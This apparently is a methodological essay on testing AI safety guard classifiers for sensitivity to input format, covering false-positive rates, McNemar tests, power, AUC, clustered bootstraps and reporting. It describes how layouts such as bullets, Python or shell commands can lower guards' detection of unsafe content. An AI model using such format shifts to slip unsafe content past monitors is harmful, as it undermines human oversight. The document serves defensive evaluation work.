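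These F1 scores are hard to interpret without false-positive rates. A guard that flags everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of unsafe items, u. Its F1 is therefore:

F1 = 2u / (1 + u)

If half the items are unsafe, a guard that flags every item would get an F1 of 66.7, slightly more than UniGuard's 66.4 on ATBench. UniGuard probably doesn't flag everything, because its F1 rises to 75 on the three quarters of ATBench items where it is most confident. But its overall score is still consistent with a very high rate of false alarms. The original guard's scores of 4 and 10 also mean that it flagged very few of the unsafe items, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more agent records, whether safe or unsafe.

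The benchmarks also contain different cases from the training set, so they test new content and new formats together, and none includes the same case in two layouts. Pham and colleagues came closer to that comparison with a retrieval test on held-out cases. For each view, they found the most similar view of another type. The two views belonged to the same case 39.5% of the time with UniGuard and 2.7% with the original guard. UniGuard had learned to recognise related cases across different kinds of input, but the test didn't measure how often its verdicts agreed.

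### Why UniGuard's result differs from Kim's

Kim's mixed-template training, by contrast, did worse than training on one template. The two experiments differ in many ways.

| | Kim's mixed training | UniGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | 779 conversations | 1,000 safety cases |
| Difference between versions | Layout only | Layout, wording and events |
| Starting model | Three guards with 8 billion parameters | Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion |
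| Weights trained | A small adapter | All weights |
| Loss | Classification | Classification, contrastive and calibration |
| How the program reads the verdict | Searches the output for "unsafe" | Takes a probability from an added classifier |
| Test | Recall on unsafe conversations | F1 on safe and unsafe items |

The number of source cases is similar, so it can't explain much, but UniGuard has about eight examples per case, which may matter more. Model size is also an unlikely cause, because the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of UniGuard scored about the same as the small one. The additional losses helped, but UniGuard's average more than doubled even without them, so mixing several kinds of input with an ordinary classification loss can work.

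The remaining candidates include Kim's use of a small adapter, deleting the chatbot's replies, and searching the output for a single word. Neither paper has evidence that distinguishes among them.

Kim's training on mixed formats also failed less badly than the headline comparison suggests. It lowered recall by at most 3.4 points, apart from Nemotron's unstable runs and Qwen3Guard's doubtful result on bullets.

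A fairer test of mixed training would apply a consistency loss to exact conversions like Kim's and include plenty of safe conversations in both training and testing.

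## How to test a classifier for sensitivity to format

A sound test runs one classifier on the same safe and unsafe items in every format and compares its verdicts item by item. Running it costs little. The main comparison in *ToolRosetta* cost about $230 for model calls and rented graphics cards, and the model calls for *Style Over Substance* cost less than $10. Most of the effort goes into preparing enough items.

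### Preparing the items

The test needs safe items as well as unsafe ones to measure false alarms. The safe items should include things people really send in each format, such as shopping lists, meeting notes and scripts. Some safe items and some unsafe items should be hard to classify, to avoid the near-perfect scores of Kim's smaller test.

A tester shouldn't select items by the classifier's verdict in one format. If the tester keeps only the unsafe items that the classifier catches in prose, recall in prose is automatically 100%. Every verdict that changes in another format then lowers recall in that format, even if the change is random.

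The tester stores each item as a list of plain strings, such as the user's messages in the Lisbon conversation, and a program inserts the strings into each template. This avoids the side effects of rewriting with a language model.

The program that converts the items into each format can introduce errors. For example, a quotation mark inside a message can end a Python string early, and a line break can split one bullet into two. A second program should extract the strings from each version and compare them with the originals. For prose, where the strings run together in a paragraph, it can at least check that the same words appear in the same order. If an item fails in one format, the tester drops it from all of them so that every format still has the same items. Someone should also read a sample in each format to confirm that the safety labels are still correct.

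### Running the classifier

Only the content's layout should vary. The chat template, the policy, the model version and the program that reads the verdict should stay fixed. With a hosted model, running the formats in mixed order helps keep an unannounced update from affecting only one of them.

To allow for spurious flips, the tester also measures the noise floor and runs a placebo version of each item. Logging the exact text that reaches the classifier is worthwhile because some software strips trailing spaces. A positive control is an edit that should change the verdict, such as replacing the unsafe passage with a harmless one. It checks that the set-up can detect a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of output quality that combined positive controls with a null test, which compared two samples from the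 same model.

The tester should record scores as well as labels. If a guard writes its verdict immediately, the score can be the probability it gives to the word "unsafe". Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such probabilities because they remove the noise from sampling an answer. If a guard reasons first, some noise remains because the reasoning is itself sampled. In that case, the tester can run each item several times and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as a coarse score.

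Repeated runs have limited value, though. In one of Miller's examples, a second run per question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour being tested. The test should use the deployed classifier's temperature.

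The tester should keep the raw outputs and count unreadable answers separately instead of treating them as "safe". In *ToolRosetta*, Claude Sonnet 5 returned nothing for the same two actions in every form, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger excluded both throughout. The output limit also matters. In *Style Over Substance*, most judges could write up to 16 tokens, but gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had a limit of 4,000 because it reasons before giving its verdict.

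### Comparing verdicts item by item

Suppose a classifier judges 300 unsafe items in prose and as bullets, with these results:

| | Caught as bullets | Missed as bullets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in prose | 231 | 24 | 255 |
| Missed in prose | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Total | 240 | 60 | 300 |

Recall falls from 85% in prose to 80% with bullets:

change in recall = (24 − 9) / 300 = 5 points

flip rate = (24 + 9) / 300 = 11%

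The other 267 items got the same verdict twice, so they carry no information about which format has higher recall. McNemar's test uses only the 33 flips. If the format made no difference to recall, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often 33 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 9:

p = 2 × [C(33,0) + C(33,1) + … + C(33,9)] / 2³³ ≈ 0.0135

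C(33,k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of 33. A p-value of 0.0135 is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is much less certain:

standard error = √((0.11 − 0.05²) / 300) ≈ 1.9 points

95% interval = 5 ± 1.96 × 1.9, or about 1.3 to 8.7 points

The exact test is rather conservative. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often several versions of the test would report a difference where none existed. Across 9,595 scenarios with a permitted false positive rate of 5%, the exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in those scenarios. In the example, it gives p ≈ 0.009.

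If the placebo flips 5% of verdicts, evenly in both directions, noise could explain nearly half of the 11% flip rate. It could not explain the fall in recall, because flips in opposite directions cancel out on average.

### How many items are enough?

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists. Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a manual page for a statistics program, gives a formula that leads to this approximation for the number of items n:

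n = (z₁√p + z₂√(p − d²))² / d²

Here p is the share of items whose verdicts disagree and d is the true change in recall. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. If 10% of verdicts disagree and recall really changes by 5 points, then:

n = (1.96 × √0.10 + 0.84 × √(0.10 − 0.05²))² / 0.05² ≈ 312

The exact test requires somewhat more items. By the same formula, a tester needs almost 1,600 safe items to detect a one-percentage-point change in the false-positive rate when 2% of verdicts disagree.

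The share of unsafe items whose two verdicts disagree is usually unknown in advance, but a paper on planning studies of medical tests, *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, gives limits for it. The lower limit is the difference in recall, and the upper limit is the share expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. For recall of 85% and 80%, the limits are 5% and 29%, so the test would need between about 155 and 909 unsafe items. A small pilot can narrow that range.

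With only 50 unsafe items, the power to detect the same 5-point change is about 20% by the formula but only about 6% for the exact test. There would be about five flips, and even if all five went in the same direction, p would be 0.0625. The exact test needs at least six flips to reach significance, and the chance of getting that many is only 38%.

A significant result from such a small test would also overstate the effect of format. The smallest significant result is six verdicts changing in one direction and none in the other, a difference of 12 points, which is more than double the true change. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe this exaggeration as a general risk of small tests in language research.

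A test with 50 unsafe items, like the one by Eiras and colleagues, can reliably detect only large changes. Even with 200 items, a result of "no significant difference" can establish very little, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out about tests of video models.

Showing that format doesn't matter requires an equivalence test. The tester sets the largest acceptable change in detection rate in advance, say 5 percentage points, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −5 and +5. If the two formats get different verdicts on 10% of items and there is no true change in the rate, the test needs about 343 unsafe items for 80% power.

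### Threshold shift or worse discrimination

In the example, recall fell by 5 points at a fixed threshold. The bullets may have lowered all the scores, or they may have made unsafe items harder to tell from safe ones. An operator who can recognise bulleted input could correct the first problem by giving that input its own threshold, but no threshold can correct the second.

Suppose the classifier also flags 60 of 1,000 safe items when they are written as prose and 30 when they are written as bullets. To compare the formats at the same false-positive rate, the tester raises the threshold for prose until the classifier flags only 30 safe items. If recall in prose is then 80%, the bullets only shifted the operating point. If it is still 84%, most of the loss comes from worse discrimination between harmful and safe items.

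The tester should choose the false-positive rate beforehand, set the thresholds on one half of the safe items and measure the results on the other half. Low rates require many safe items, because at 1% a threshold set on 300 items depends on only three of them.

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the AUC, which Fomin used to measure probes. The AUC equals the share of unsafe-safe pairs in which the unsafe item scores higher, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

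Suppose two unsafe items score 0.9 and 0.6 in prose, and two safe ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The unsafe item scores higher in three of the four unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. If bullets lower every score by 0.25, the order and the AUC stay the same. But at a threshold of 0.5, recall falls from 100% to 50% and the false-positive rate falls from 50% to zero.

AUC gives equal weight to all false-positive rates, including ones that no operator would accept. Two formats can have the same AUC but very different recall at a 1% false-positive rate, so a tester should report both measures.

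Without scores, the cause often stays unclear, as it did for TS-Guard on shell commands.

### Items from the same conversation

McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent. Several excerpts from one conversation aren't, and neither are ten paraphrases of one request.

If the 300 unsafe items were three excerpts from each of 100 conversations, and excerpts from the same conversation always flipped together, the split of 24 to 9 would represent eight conversations against three. The exact p-value would then rise from 0.0135 to 0.23. Real excerpts would be less closely linked, but the effect can still be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error.

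A clustered bootstrap handles this by drawing whole conversations. From 100 conversations, a program draws 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every excerpt from each drawn conversation, in every format, and recalculates the change in recall. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. *ToolRosetta* used this method with 1,000 repetitions, drawing whole agent runs instead of single actions.

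The method also works for AUC and for recall at a fixed false-positive rate, as long as the program resets the thresholds in every repetition. It is unreliable with only a few conversations.

### Testing fine-tuned classifiers

If a developer trains a separate classifier for each format, the test needs a full grid of training formats by test formats. Kim's recall figures for Qwen3Guard fill six of its fifteen cells:

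| Training format | Tested on bullets | Tested on numbers | Tested on Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | – | – | – |
| Bullets | 93.8% | – | – |
| Numbers | – | 33.6% | – |
| Python | – | – | 30.6% |
| All three mixed | 31.4% | 30.2% | 27.2% |

Differences along a row show the effect of layout, and differences down a column show the effect of training.

Every trained row needs several random seeds, preferably the same ones. The seed is then the unit of repetition, because all the verdicts from one run depend on the same weights. A lucky run can raise recall on thousands of items together, and testing it on thousands more would only measure that one model more precisely. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, express this as a sum:

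variance of a run's result = variance between seeds + variance from the choice of items

A larger test set reduces only the second part. More runs are needed to average out the first.

If the three runs per template in Kim's published Nemotron results reflect the true spread, detecting a 20-point gap between bullets and numbers with 80% power would take about 13 runs per template. But three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with a cautious upper estimate of the pilot's variance made the main experiment much less likely to be too small.

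Showing that two training methods are equally good can be just as demanding. In one of Knopov and Shvai's comparisons, two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of showing that the methods' AUCs were within 0.01 of each other. An 80% chance would have taken 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) notes that five paired seeds can't reach p < 0.05 on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common test for paired results, even if all five differences are in the same direction. The lowest possible p-value is 0.0625 with five seeds and 0.031 with six.

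*The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced a bootstrap that estimates confidence intervals by drawing both seeds and test items with replacement, but this can't make up for having too few seeds.

Five seeds for each of the four trained rows would take 20 training runs. Kim's runs each took half an hour, so all 20 would take about ten hours of computing.

### Correcting for many formats

The more formats a tester tries, the more likely one is to look different by chance. Holm's correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. An adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it. If the p-value of 0.0135 for bullets in the example were the smallest among six formats, it would become 0.081, which is no longer significant.

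In *Style Over Substance*, one result for Llama Guard 4 lost significance at the 0.05 level after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding a reflection on ethics to harmful replies changed ten verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and one from "safe" to "unsafe". The p-value was 0.012 on its own and 0.070 after Holm's correction for nine additions.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding. In a broad search for formats to study further, a tester may prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of findings that are false and misses fewer real effects. Either way, the correction has to cover every comparison the tester ran, including unreported ones. The free Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes both corrections, McNemar's test and a clustered bootstrap.

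### Reporting the results

A report should give recall and the false-positive rate for every format, with confidence intervals, and the number of flips in each direction. An average across formats should weight each format by its share of the input the classifier will receive. If 95% of that input is prose, giving Python code equal weight would be misleading.

The score for the worst format should be reported separately, because an average can hide it. In *ToolRosetta*, TS-Guard fell from fifth to last of eight guards on AgentHarm when the format was shell commands. But the lowest of many scores tends to be low partly by chance. If ten formats had the same true recall and any two disagreed on 10% of 300 unsafe items, the lowest score would still be about 2 points below the average. Identifying the worst format on half of the items and measuring its recall on the other half avoids this bias.

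To repeat the test, other people need the exact templates, including spaces and line breaks, as well as the chat template, the model version and the code that reads the verdict. Releasing the raw output for each item would also let them answer questions that they couldn't answer from summary figures alone.
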